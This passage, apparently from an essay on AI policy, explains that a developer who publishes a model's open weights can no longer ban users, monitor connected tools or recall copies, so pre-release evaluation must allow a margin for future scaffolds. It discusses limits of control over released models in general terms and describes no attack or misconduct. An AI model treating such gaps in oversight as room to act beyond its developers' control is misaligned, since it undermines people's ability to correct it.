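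A developer loses these options when it publishes a model's weights. It can't ban users, see which tools they connect or recall the copies they have downloaded. Outside providers can still block some uses, as when a bank freezes an account or a website blocks an automated visitor, but no provider can switch off a password cracker on the user's own computer. Anyone who keeps a copy of the model can also combine it with tools and scaffolds that appear years later. The developer can prevent this only before release, when evaluators have to leave a safety margin for tools that don't yet exist.
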